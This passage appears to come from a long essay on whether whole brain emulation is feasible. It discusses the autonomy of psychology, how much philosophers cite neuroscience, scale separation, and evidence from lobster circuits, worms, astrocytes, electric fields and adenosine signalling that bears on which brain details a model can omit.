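McGrath and Russin think that two claims, both called autonomy, have become confused. Ontological autonomy is the claim that kinds of mental state are not kinds of brain state. Methodological autonomy is the claim that researchers can and must study the mind independently of the brain. McGrath and Russin accept multiple realizability and agree that, given some plausible assumptions, it supports ontological autonomy, but they deny that it supports methodological autonomy.

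They argue by analogy with chess. People can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so being a pawn doesn't depend on having a particular shape or material. Someone who studies pawn strategy can ignore what the pawns are made of because they already know the rules. Someone who has to work out the rules by watching people play can use the pieces' physical features as clues. If all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, that strongly suggests they move in the same way. Coconuts might not provide this clue, but it is still useful on a wooden board. Psychologists don't know the rules either, and facts about the brain are among their clues.

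This seems right, though it shows only that facts about the brain could help. Whether they do depends on whether researchers can interpret them, as McGrath and Russin acknowledge, and the shape of a pawn is much easier to interpret than the chemistry of a synapse. Someone could still argue from the record of neuroscience that psychologists have so far learned little from it about how the mind works, but that wouldn't follow from multiple realizability.

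McGrath and Russin find the mistaken inference on both sides of the dispute. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that artificial neural networks might at best be a "mere implementation" of a program that manipulates symbols, in which case psychologists could ignore them, much as they could ignore neurons. McGrath and Russin reply that this argument uses "implementation" in two senses. If someone has specified every rule in advance, as in chess, an implementation can teach us nothing new about the rules. But psychologists' concepts are rarely that exact, so a network that implements something like grammar might show that grammar isn't quite what linguists thought.

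Bechtel and Mundale argued that neuroscience's success in guiding psychology is evidence against multiple realizability, the view that the same mental state can have different physical bases. But if brain research can be informative even when that view is true, its success isn't evidence against it.

Cao objects to the autonomy of psychology on different grounds, arguing that it depends on an empirical claim, so a theory that presumes it "from the armchair" has a fault. Cao is replying to philosophers who might say that functionalism without multiple realizability is hardly functionalism, because it no longer secures that autonomy. Functionalism itself would survive without autonomy. A functionalist and an identity theorist could agree about exactly which creatures have minds and disagree only about why.

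Proposals for whole brain emulation don't rely on methodological autonomy. If psychologists could discover everything about a person's mind without studying the brain, programmers could write the mind directly, without slicing or scanning anything. Sandberg and Bostrom propose to copy the brain because no such psychology exists. Emulation therefore depends on neuroscience to establish what to copy, but one of the main reasons for thinking that the copy would have a mind comes from philosophers who thought they could leave neuroscience aside.

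### The philosophers who kept to the brain

Some philosophers still wanted to use neuroscience. According to Petrovich and Viola's *Mapping the philosophy and neuroscience nexus through citation analysis* (2024), a 1978 report to the Sloan Foundation on the state of cognitive science found no formally recognised field between philosophy and neuroscience, and Patricia Churchland tried to create one with *Neurophilosophy* (1986). She thought that philosophical and scientific problems are continuous, and that philosophers should pay more attention to discoveries about the brain and less to the analysis of language.

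In 2000 Bickle, one of her most enthusiastic followers, founded a journal called *Brain and Mind* for philosophers and neuroscientists. It closed after four years because too few people submitted papers. Bickle later suggested that the people who joined the field were more interested in neuroscience itself than in using it to transform the old philosophical problems. Neurophilosophy did well as a specialism, but most philosophers of mind could carry on without it.

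Cao belongs to this tradition, and traces it from Patricia and Paul Churchland through Bechtel, Bickle and Carl Craver. These philosophers disagree about a good deal, but they share the view that biological detail matters to how the mind works. Bickle looks for explanations of the mind in molecules, while Bechtel and Craver are better known for describing mechanisms at several levels.

Chirimuuta argues in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) that the success of computational descriptions in neuroscience doesn't show that the brain is literally a computer. Brains are too complicated to study whole, so neuroscientists simplify, using controlled experiments, equations with few variables and comparisons with computers. In Chirimuuta's view, a computational description of the brain is one of these simplifications, which scientists choose because it helps them to predict and explain. Polger and Shapiro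 use Chirimuuta's earlier papers to make a similar point, and note that in neuroscience "computation" is sometimes just a placeholder for whatever goes on inside the head.

A simplification isn't arbitrary just because scientists chose it. Physicists who ignore air resistance when they calculate how a cannonball falls get nearly the right answer, because air resistance makes little difference to cannonballs. They would get the wrong answer for a feather. Similarly, if a computational model predicts brain activity well in new conditions, that is evidence that the details it omits make little difference in those conditions. But an upload would have to work in all the conditions of a person's life, and a description that suits a laboratory task might omit something that matters elsewhere. Chirimuuta's argument doesn't show that computational descriptions omit anything an upload would need, but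 it does mean that their usefulness is only weak evidence that they don't.

### How much neuroscience philosophers cite

Several researchers have measured how close philosophy of mind now is to the empirical sciences. *Philosophers are doing something different now* (Knobe, 2015) compared 85 highly cited papers about the mind from 1960 to 1999 with 157 from the same journals from 2009 to 2013. In the earlier group, 62.4 percent used only a priori reasoning, with no empirical results. In the later group, only 11.5 percent did, while 61.8 percent relied on other people's empirical research and 26.8 percent reported new experiments, which none of the earlier papers had done.

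This is a large change, but mostly toward topics other than neuroscience. The most common topics in the later group were perception, how people judge what others know, how they understand other minds, and moral thinking. Only 3 of the 157 papers were about foundational issues in neuroscience, though papers on other topics may have used neuroscience too. A later blog post, Knobe's (2024) *Philosophy of Mind is Very Different Now*, describes a field that once concentrated on questions such as the mind-body problem and now works on a wide range of topics. A philosopher who moves from the mind-body problem to moral psychology becomes more empirical without testing whether the mind depends on the brain's hardware.

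Petrovich and Viola counted citations in 231 philosophy journals from 1980 to 2023. Until 2000, about 3 percent of papers cited at least one neuroscience publication. The proportion then rose steadily to 14.6 percent in 2023. Over the whole period, it was 16.2 percent in a group of journals centred on philosophy of mind, 13.6 percent in philosophy of science, and 4.7 percent in the mainstream analytic journals, such as *Mind* and *Noûs*. The proportion of neuroscience papers that cited any philosophy rose from 0.4 percent to 1.5 percent. Petrovich and Viola conclude that there was a successful reform but no revolution.

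So the tie has clearly strengthened, although these figures probably miss some of it. The database doesn't include books, and only about a third of the citations in the philosophy journals are to works it covers. On the other hand, a single passing citation is enough for a paper to count.

Petrovich and Viola also asked which parts of neuroscience philosophers cite:

| Area of neuroscience | Share of neuroscience papers | Share of the neuroscience papers that philosophers cite |
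|---|---|---|
| Cognitive and systems | 25.3% | 52.7% |
| Molecular and cellular | 37.0% | 22.1% |

They take this as support for the idea that psychology links the two fields. The link to neuroscience proper may be even weaker than the table suggests, because their neuroscience journals include *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which also publishes psychology. Philosophers have cited more than half of its papers. One of these, a review of whether chimpanzees understand other minds, is about behaviour, but citing it counts as citing neuroscience.

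That review is also one of the 13 highly cited scientific articles covered in *A Co-Citation Analysis of Cross-Disciplinarity in the Empirically-Informed Philosophy of Mind* (Yan and Liao 2023), which examined how 278 philosophy papers used them. In 117 papers, the philosopher used the article only to set up a question or an argument. In 86, the article was only loosely connected with the topic. In 73, the philosopher criticised, revised or extended a scientific theory. One paper combined its own data with the article's, and one combined methods. Twelve of the 13 articles were reviews or theoretical papers, and the other reported a new experiment. Yan and Liao chose articles that many philosophers cite, so their sample may underrepresent specialists who work closely with laboratory results.

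More than half of the 73 papers that reworked a theory were about one family of ideas, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. The best-known version is Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a mathematical theory meant to unify other theories of how the whole brain works. So when philosophers engage with neuroscience in depth, they often choose a part of it that is already very abstract. Such a theory can be valuable, but we can't use it to determine whether a model of the brain could leave out astrocytes.

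Surveys of philosophers' opinions don't make up for this. In 2020, 1,785 philosophers answered a survey by the philosophy database PhilPapers, about 23 percent of those invited. Functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, favoured by about a third of those who answered that question. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives another question as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Just over half chose death, and just over a quarter chose survival.

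This doesn't mean that most philosophers think an upload would have no mind, since a person might expect the emulation to be conscious and still think it would be somebody else. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, and 40 percent chose death against 35 percent for survival, even though the copy would have an ordinary living brain. The wider margin against uploading suggests that the change to a digital computer also matters to some philosophers, but the answers don't show why.

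Philosophers' opinions on multiple realization are weak evidence. Polger and Shapiro looked through the 79 essays in the 2021 edition of a philosophy of mind anthology edited by Chalmers and found fewer than six that seriously considered that multiple realization might be false, all first published more than forty years earlier. A consensus that students absorb this way could still be correct, but its popularity adds little to the original arguments, which did not establish the crucial facts about brains.

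Philosophy's ties to neuroscience are weak, but Fodor and Putnam could still have been right, by luck, that the brain's hardware doesn't matter. Fodor's argument doesn't establish that a computer could have a human mind, though, and studying human behaviour can't show which parts of a neuron a model may omit. That evidence has to come largely from research on cells, synapses and molecules, which philosophers cite less than its share of neuroscience would suggest.

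## Which details of the brain can be ignored

An upload wouldn't have to copy everything in a brain, since nobody thinks a person's mind depends on the position of every water molecule. But Cao's list of what neurons do suggests that copying only the spikes and synapses might leave out too much. Uploading requires the brain to have scale separation, which would let a model ignore details below some level between these extremes.

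### Logic gates and neurons

Computers have scale separation because engineers build it into them. A logic gate is a small circuit that takes in one or two voltages and puts out another. Suppose that 1 volt stands for a one and 0 volts for a zero. If electrical noise lowers an input from 1 volt to 0.9, the gate still puts out a voltage very close to 0 or 1. Each gate removes small errors like this before they can grow over billions of steps, so a programmer can ignore the exact voltages.

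Neurons don't reliably filter out small changes in voltage. A neuron adds up its inputs, and when the total is close to the threshold for firing, a tiny change in voltage can determine whether the cell fires. If the cell would have fired anyway, the change can still make it fire slightly earlier or later. The spike is all-or-nothing, but the voltage changes that lead up to it are graded, and so is the spike's effect on the next cell. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed.

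Small differences might still average out across many neurons, as the motions of air molecules average out into a steady pressure. The notation for emulation helps to make this more exact, with x(t) as the complete state of a brain and I as its input. Let φ be a coarse description that keeps some facts about the state and drops the rest, such as a list of which neurons are firing. The brain has scale separation at the level of φ if there is a rule F such that

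φ(x(t+1)) ≈ F(I, φ(x(t)))

In other words, someone could work out the next coarse state from the present one and the input, without the details φ drops. One can test this by giving the same input to two brains that match under the coarse description but differ in those details. If their coarse states drift apart by more than the acceptable error, φ has dropped a detail that matters.

Only some physical systems pass this kind of test. Physicists can predict how the large-scale patterns of light in a laser grow and decay without tracking its atoms, even though the atoms interact with the light. In a turbulent fluid, small swirls keep affecting large ones, so a prediction has to include both. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is more like the laser, and accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no level below which details could be ignored.

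### Eleven levels of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain, adapted from a scheme John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the previous level and adds something to it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
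| 3 | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spikes, and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages in the parts of each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the chemicals involved in metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are |
| 8 | How proteins join into larger complexes |
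| 9 | Where those complexes are, and the internal geometry of cells |
| 10 | The positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Modellers need much less understanding but much more computing power as they move down this table. At level 1, they would have to know how the mind works. At level 10, they would mostly need to know how molecules behave, but would have to track an enormous number of them.

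In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants guessed that emulation would need a level of detail between level 4 and level 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, until modellers learned from experience what they could leave out. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, but that level 6 was probably needed to capture the contributions of ion channels, proteins and chance events at synapses. All of these were guesses by people already interested in emulation, who had no emulations to test them on.

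Level 6 includes ATP and nitric oxide, so much of the chemistry on Cao's list is within the range the roadmap considers. But the levels differ mostly in how fine their detail is, and a model that included every ion channel in every neuron could still omit astrocytes or electric fields. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss these in a separate section, "Complications and exotica", and suggest using early emulations to find out how much they matter.

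Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the workshop, criticises its white paper in *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview published by MIRI, an AI safety organisation. He says the paper concentrated almost entirely on collecting data about structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown "black box" does from its inputs and outputs. This is a good objection, because finding out whether a model at level 5 is good enough requires giving real neurons a range of inputs, recording what they do, and checking whether the model predicts it.

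### Did evolution separate the mind from its hardware?

Without such tests, one can still ask whether scale separation is the kind of thing we should expect brains to have. Euan McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, argues that it isn't. For a mind to be software, in McLean's sense, there must be a description of the brain that is simple enough for a computer on Earth to run, that predicts its own future without help from lower-level details, and that captures everything about the person's experience. McLean gives three reasons to doubt that evolution produced a brain with such a description:

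1. Engineers separate software from hardware so that many different machines can run the same program. A brain only ever has to run one mind, so it would gain nothing from this.
2. Separation wastes energy. Neuromorphic computers, whose hardware engineers match closely to the job, can be 10,000 times more energy efficient than ordinary processors.
3. Natural selection doesn't plan ahead. It is like a hurried programmer who adds each new feature by changing whatever lines of code are nearest, until every part of the program depends on every other part.

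McLean concludes that a practical computer probably couldn't recreate the conscious experience of a particular brain.

Scale separation has another benefit that the first reason does not account for. A brain never has to move to new hardware, but its own hardware keeps changing as cells die, proteins wear out, and body temperature rises and falls. An animal whose behaviour depended on every molecular detail would not survive for long, so natural selection should favour brains that tolerate a good deal of variation. Seth Herd, who has worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, similarly argues in the comments on McLean's essay that if consciousness required all the complex interactions McLean describes, people would lose consciousness whenever they were near a magnet or their salt balance was off.

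This reply has limits too, because a brain that tolerates ordinary variation in a chemical might not tolerate its absence. Similarly, people can think at body temperatures of 36 or 38 degrees, but a model might still need to include temperature's effect on neurons.

Other commenters thought that McLean had set the standard too high. Charlie Steiner pointed out that no interesting system, including a laptop with a wiring fault, is perfectly predictable from a coarse description. McLean agreed that it is a matter of degree, but maintained that the brain is less predictable in this way than people might expect. JBlack objected that even if no practical computer could copy one brain perfectly, it wouldn't follow that no emulation could be conscious. McLean accepted this too, and replied that the essay was only about whether an emulation would have the same experience as the original.

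Steven Byrnes criticises the idea of "the same experience" with a thought experiment in which a building manager secretly flips a coin and sets the heating to either 20 or 20.1 degrees. The difference slightly changes activity at a few of a tenant's synapses, and eventually leads the tenant to have different thoughts. Either way, it is the same tenant, with the same memories, skills and goals. Byrnes also compares the mind to the video game *Super Mario 64*. If the game is compiled for two chips that round numbers differently, the two versions will eventually respond differently to the same long sequence of button presses, but anyone would recognise them as the same game.

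This is the best of the objections, and it is consistent with Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, which only requires a model's error to be smaller than the brain's own noise. But it applies only to details whose effects are like noise, such as a temperature change of a tenth of a degree, which doesn't push the tenant's thoughts in any particular direction. Leaving out a chemical that makes people sleepy would change the mind systematically, and an upload that never got tired might eventually become quite a different person.

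McLean replied to the sceptics that there are so many candidate mechanisms that at least one probably matters. If there were twenty, each with an independent 10 percent chance of mattering, the chance that at least one mattered would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. But on average only two of the twenty would matter, and modellers could try to add them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds therefore says that McLean must also show that adding them would take a lot of computation. He would be satisfied with a simulation that differs from the original person no more than that person does when very sleep-deprived.

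McLean thinks modeling the mechanisms would take a lot of computation because they depend on one another. To model ATP properly, one would need to model what affects its movement, including electric fields and heat, and then whatever affects those. The list could in principle go on forever, but so could a similar list for a laptop. The amount of computation needed depends on how quickly the effects become too small to matter, and we can't settle that by reasoning about evolution.

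### Twenty million model circuits

Neuroscientists have used a small circuit in lobsters and crabs to study which details matter. It is part of the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles, and it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts of spikes in a repeating sequence. The circuit is well suited to this work because it has few neurons, researchers know how they connect, and it is easy to tell whether the rhythm is right.

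Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of this circuit. They built a simplified model with three neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions each of two neurons and six of the third, with different amounts of the various ion channels in each version. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no effect to strong enough to control the receiving cell's voltage almost completely. This gave 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 of synapses, and they simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

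About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared these with recordings from 99 real lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Of these circuits, 452,516, or 2.2 percent of the original total, fell within the normal range on all 15. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and most of the synapses could have any strength in the range tested. In one pair of circuits with very similar rhythms, every property the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three.

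This is another example of degeneracy, and it is encouraging for uploading because it suggests that a model doesn't need exactly the right value for every ion channel and synapse. Even in an animal, there may be no single correct value for each, as long as the values work together.

However, almost 98 percent of the circuits failed to produce a normal rhythm, so a modeller can't choose the settings carelessly. Some circuits with identical synapses behaved very differently because their neurons had different ion channels. One produced a normal sequence, while in another, two of the cells never fired. Even someone who knew every connection in such a circuit and its strength couldn't tell which rhythm the circuit would produce.

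A model with the right rhythm might still have the wrong properties. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) defines a neuron as degenerate if very different sets of properties can produce equivalent activity over time, such as bursting at the same frequency. The paper points out that neurons matched in this way respond to the same disturbance in highly variable and unpredictable ways.

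So an upload could match someone's brain activity very well on the day of the scan and then react differently to fear, fever or a glass of wine. Prinz and colleagues note that a real circuit also has to work while various chemicals are changing its neurons, and that this might narrow the range of workable settings. Similarly, a modeller could rule out more wrong settings by testing a circuit under many conditions.

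Later work suggests that a wiring diagram also omits some of the most important settings. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 different models of the pyloric circuit that all produced a normal rhythm. Each model had 27 settings for the ion channels in its neurons and seven for its synapses. The researchers changed either the channel settings or the synapse settings by random amounts, up to 100% in either direction, and counted how often the rhythm survived. All 100 models were more sensitive to changes in the channels than in the synapses.

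A connectome doesn't record ion channels, so this result counts against working from a connectome alone. It might not apply to the human cortex, because all the synapses in the model are inhibitory (they make the receiving cell less likely to fire). The researchers say that synapses may matter more in circuits where excitation dominates.

The exact wiring matters too, at least for some purposes. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) describes a network built from the connectome of a fly larva, without adjusting any numbers to fit recordings, and compares it with networks that had the same number of connections per neuron and the same connection strengths but different wiring. Almost all of these networks amplified signals to a similar degree and had equally complex activity overall, but where an input travelled and which neurons dominated the main patterns of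 activity depended on the exact wiring. Whether a detail can be ignored therefore depends on the question, and an upload would have to get all the answers roughly right.

According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, theoretical work has established that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many different patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which one actually occurs. If that holds for human brains, uploaders wouldn't need to record every neuron, but they would still need some recordings from the living person.

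### Stable patterns at a middle scale

Chirimuuta (2018) looks for stable patterns above the level of single cells and small circuits. As quoted in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, she thinks living cells can be crucial to what the nervous system does even if different arrangements of them do the same thing. The pyloric rhythm fits this view fairly well. Ion channels and synapses can differ greatly between circuits with the same rhythm, and listing those differences would obscure the shared rhythm.

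The person is another pattern that survives a lot of disturbance. Sandberg and Bostrom mention people who recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, even though their brain activity had stopped for a while. This suggests that an upload could work without a record of which neurons were firing at the moment of the scan, and might lose only the most recent memories. Whatever makes someone the same person afterwards must be in the brain's more lasting structure.

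But a stable pattern isn't enough for scale separation. Knowing the shape of Chirimuuta's tornado doesn't tell anyone where it will go next. Two lobsters could have the same pyloric rhythm today and react differently to the same disturbance tomorrow, in which case a description of the rhythm alone would fail the test for scale separation. Chirimuuta is probably right that middle-scale patterns exist and help explain what brains do, but an uploader also needs them to be predictable.

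Cao doubts this will work, and borrows the philosopher William Wimsatt's term "causal thicket" for systems that have no single natural scale at which to study them. Wimsatt thinks brains, minds and societies are mostly causal thickets.

Work on degenerate circuits suggests that neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, might restore some of the predictability. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* argues that neuromodulators can robustly switch a degenerate network from one rhythm to another while its connections stay fixed, whereas changing the connections is unreliable. If brains use neuromodulators in this way, a middle-scale description would have to include them.

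### Neuropeptides and neuromodulators

Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation would probably have to model all the interactions of neuromodulators, because these chemicals affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness. They report that scientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators by 2008. Dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine are examples. Neurons also release neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Many of these chemicals spread beyond synapses, as nitric oxide does.

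The worm *C. elegans* provides the clearest test of how much a wiring diagram misses. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others, in 113 worms. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 of these pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

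They then used the connectome to predict these responses, with a model that followed signals along every possible path. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly, but the model's R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strength of each connection, and whether it excited or inhibited the next cell, improved the predictions only somewhat.

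Randi and colleagues suspected that some signals were travelling outside the synapses. They repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release the packets that carry neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. The connectome predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, though still badly. In 53 pairs of neurons, the second neuron responded in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in mutants, so these pairs may communicate without any synapses. Some signals of this kind took less than a second, so they weren't all slow background changes.

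There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The engineered worms were much less active than normal ones, and the researchers held them still. The model relied on assumptions about timing that could explain some of its errors. A worm's head is so small that a chemical can cross it quickly, but such signals may be slower and weaker over the longer distances in mammal brains.

More encouragingly, the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the connectome did. The researchers didn't need to know whether a signal travelled by synapse or by diffusion, because the measurements included both. This is the kind of system identification that Koene wants, but it would be hard to do for a person. At one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain once would take about 82,000 years.

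A scan might help instead. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of the worm's neuropeptide signals, which researchers inferred from each neuron's position, the genes active in it, and laboratory tests of which peptides bind to which receptors. Such a map could become part of a model. Electron microscopes don't reveal receptors, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that light microscopes can show synapses, and can also label particular molecules. They report that brain models still mostly leave out neuromodulation.

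Modelling how chemicals spread between brain cells would be a large calculation, but of a familiar kind. The model would have to divide the space between cells into small volumes and track how much of each chemical was in each one. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which the dopamine from a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away, and half of it was gone after 100 milliseconds.

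### Computation inside one neuron

Because a neuron's dendrites can produce local spikes, the same inputs can have different effects depending on where they arrive. Suppose a neuron has ten branches, and each produces a local spike if at least three of its synapses are active together. The cell fires if at least two branches spike. Six active synapses will make the cell fire if they are in groups of three on two branches, but not if they are on six different branches. A model that simply adds up the cell's inputs gets a total of six both times, so it can't be right in both cases.

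Herd thinks such effects are probably important but not a serious obstacle, since they resemble adding extra layers of simple neurons to the network. In the example, the neuron is exactly equivalent to ten small units that each need three inputs, connected to an eleventh that needs two. Herd adds that dendrites use the same kinds of ion channels as the rest of the cell, so modellers wouldn't need to represent individual molecules.

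Real dendrites are more complicated than the example. A branch can release transmitter on its own, so the unit representing it would need its own outputs. The number of units and their thresholds would also differ between neurons. Electron microscopy captures the shape of the branches and the position of each synapse, which is much of what a modeller needs, but it misses the ion channels that determine how easily each branch spikes. Level 5 of the roadmap covers all of this by dividing each cell into compartments, which makes the model much larger.

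### Astrocytes

Neuroscientists long regarded astrocytes and the brain's other non-neuronal cells, called glia, as mere support. There is now good evidence that astrocytes carry signals that change behaviour. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, studied young zebrafish, which give up for a while after repeatedly trying to swim and getting nowhere. Norepinephrine first stimulates the fish and later suppresses its swimming. The suppression depends on astroglia, the fish's equivalent of astrocytes, which respond to norepinephrine by releasing ATP. Outside the cells, the ATP turns into adenosine, which acts on neurons in the hindbrain. A model containing only the neurons and their direct responses to norepinephrine would reproduce the stimulation but not this way of giving up.

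Something similar happens in mammals. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, a 2025 review, describes how norepinephrine makes astrocytes in the hippocampus release ATP and adenosine, which weaken transmission at nearby synapses. Norepinephrine also makes astrocytes there supply neurons with lactate, a fuel, while memories form. *The emerging role of astrocytes in spatial cognition, action and Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, reports that astrocytes in part of the hippocampus carry information about an animal's location, and that groups of them become associated with what the animal has learned.

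This last point could be the most important for uploading. If astrocytes hold part of a person's memories, a scan would have to capture the state of each one, whereas if they only adjust how neurons behave, a modeller could perhaps use the same standard astrocytes for everyone. Astrocyte activity that accompanies learning doesn't show that astrocytes store anything, since they might only be responding to neurons that do.

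Electron microscopy shows the shape of astrocytes and where they touch synapses, but not their receptors or the changes in calcium that accompany their activity. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modelling glia in as much detail as neurons would increase the storage needed at least tenfold. Processing would increase by much less, because calcium in glia changes over seconds, so a computer could update it far less often than a neuron's voltage.

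### Electric fields

When a neuron fires, the currents it produces flow through the fluid around it and can slightly change the voltage of its neighbours. These ephaptic effects don't involve synapses, so a connectome doesn't include them.

The evidence that electric fields between neurons matter in a healthy human brain is fairly weak. Sandberg and Bostrom mention claims that neurons in the hippocampus communicate through these fields. They think this happens only locally, for example in the olfactory system and in bundles of nerve fibres that have lost their insulation, because most neurons have too much fluid or insulation between them. They also note that the nervous system is relatively insensitive to everyday electric fields from outside, but that doesn't show much about the field right next to an active neuron, which could be quite different from that of a household appliance.

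Researchers often study neurons in thin slices of living brain tissue. Cao points out that cells in slices are much more likely to fall into rhythms that are rare in the intact brain. An effect that depends on many neurons firing together could therefore look more important in a slice than it is in the intact brain.

Electric fields may be the easiest omitted detail to add back. A modeller wouldn't need to scan them, since they can be calculated from the currents in the cells and the shape of the space between them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that representing the fields in a human brain would take about 1.4 trillion volumes, each about ten micrometres across. Storing them would need something like 10 terabytes, which is little compared with the rest of an emulation. Computing the fields would take about as much processing as a detailed model of every neuron and glial cell, so including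 them might double the work but wouldn't make it infeasible.

A program that calculates the fields' effects on neurons would not produce the same fields in the computer. Whether that matters depends on whether functional sufficiency is true. Godfrey-Smith, who thinks the physical layout of brain activity affects experience, might say it matters.

### Metabolic signals

The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's oxygen and glucose, and part of its signalling depends on how much energy it is using. *Adenosine Signaling as a Central Integrative Network in Cellular Stress Responses*, a 2026 review, explains the best-known case. Active neurons use up ATP, and ATP outside the cells breaks down into adenosine, which binds to receptors on neurons and reduces the amount of transmitter they release. A busy part of the brain therefore tends to become less active, which saves energy and protects the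 cells from damage. Adenosine also seems to be a main reason mammals become sleepy after a long time awake, and caffeine keeps people alert by blocking its receptors.

So we already know that leaving this signal out would change the mind, since a dose of caffeine partly does so. It doesn't follow that a model must track every molecule of ATP. A modeller might start with one number, A, for the amount of adenosine in a small region:

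dA/dt = a·r − A/τ

Here r is the firing rate of the neurons in the region, a is how much adenosine each spike adds, and τ is how long the adenosine takes to clear. The model would reduce transmitter release as the adenosine level A rises. This would give an upload something like tiredness with very little extra computation.

McLean doubts that such averages would be good enough, because ATP also affects neurons in several other ways, including through waves of activity in astrocytes and the release of calcium inside cells. Knowing that ATP has these other effects doesn't tell us how much accuracy an average would lose. Sandberg and Bostrom are less concerned about the body's chemistry in general, which they consider relatively simple to model compared with the brain. They estimate that it involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change no faster than once a second.

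A scan can't record how much ATP or adenosine the living brain contained, but it wouldn't need to, since these levels change constantly. It would need to show how many adenosine receptors each cell has, and perhaps the enzymes that produce and remove adenosine. Molecular labels could in principle reveal these, since they are all proteins.

### What adding the details would take

| Feature | Evidence that it affects neurons | What an electron microscope shows | What a model would need |
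|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropeptides and neuromodulators | 53 pairs of worm neurons that seem to communicate without synapses | Very little about receptors | The spread of over 200 chemicals |
| Dendrites | Local spikes in single branches | Shape and synapses, not ion channels | Many compartments for each neuron |
| Astrocytes | Suppression of swimming in zebrafish | Shape, not receptors or calcium | At least ten times the storage |
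| Electric fields | Local effects in a few places | Most of the geometry | About 10 terabytes, and perhaps twice the processing |
| Metabolic signals | Adenosine reduces transmitter release | Neither concentrations nor receptors | Slowly changing chemical levels |

Every feature in the table could be modeled, and a defender of uploading can always reply that the next version will include the next discovery. But writing an equation for a feature is much easier than finding the right numbers for one person. Someone has to measure those numbers, infer them from the scan or guess them, and each new feature adds more. As the lobster circuits show, many combinations of guesses can reproduce the same recordings and still wrongly predict what the brain would do in new conditions.

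Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and think only experiments can settle it. They recommend collecting complete data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies. Researchers could then remove one feature at a time from a model and see whether its predictions get worse, much as Randi and colleagues removed a type of signal from living worms. This seems the right way to find out, although the results may not apply to people. A worm has about 300 neurons, and a detail that doesn't affect how it moves in a dish might still affect how well a person remembers a conversation from ten years ago.

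## What the brain models built so far can and cannot reproduce

Researchers have built models of worm, fly, fish, mouse and human brains. All of them omit things that real brains contain, so we can use them to test whether the omitted things matter. If a model without astrocytes correctly predicts what an animal's neurons do, astrocytes probably matter little to that prediction. A wrong prediction is harder to interpret, because the model could be missing a detail or using the wrong value for one it includes.

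### The worm

Nobody has faithfully emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, although researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and an ordinary computer can easily simulate its roughly 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues date early models of its movement to 1991. OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl. But researchers have measured the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm's modellers had to estimate the others from related channels in other species.

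BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, is more complete in some ways. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons. The modellers divided these into compartments less than two micrometres long and gave them 14 types of ion channel. They checked five neurons against electrical recordings and used those five as guides for modelling the rest. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the neurons' activity roughly matched those in living worms. The simulated body has 96 muscles, sends signals back to the neurons, and moves toward an attractive chemical in realistic zigzags.

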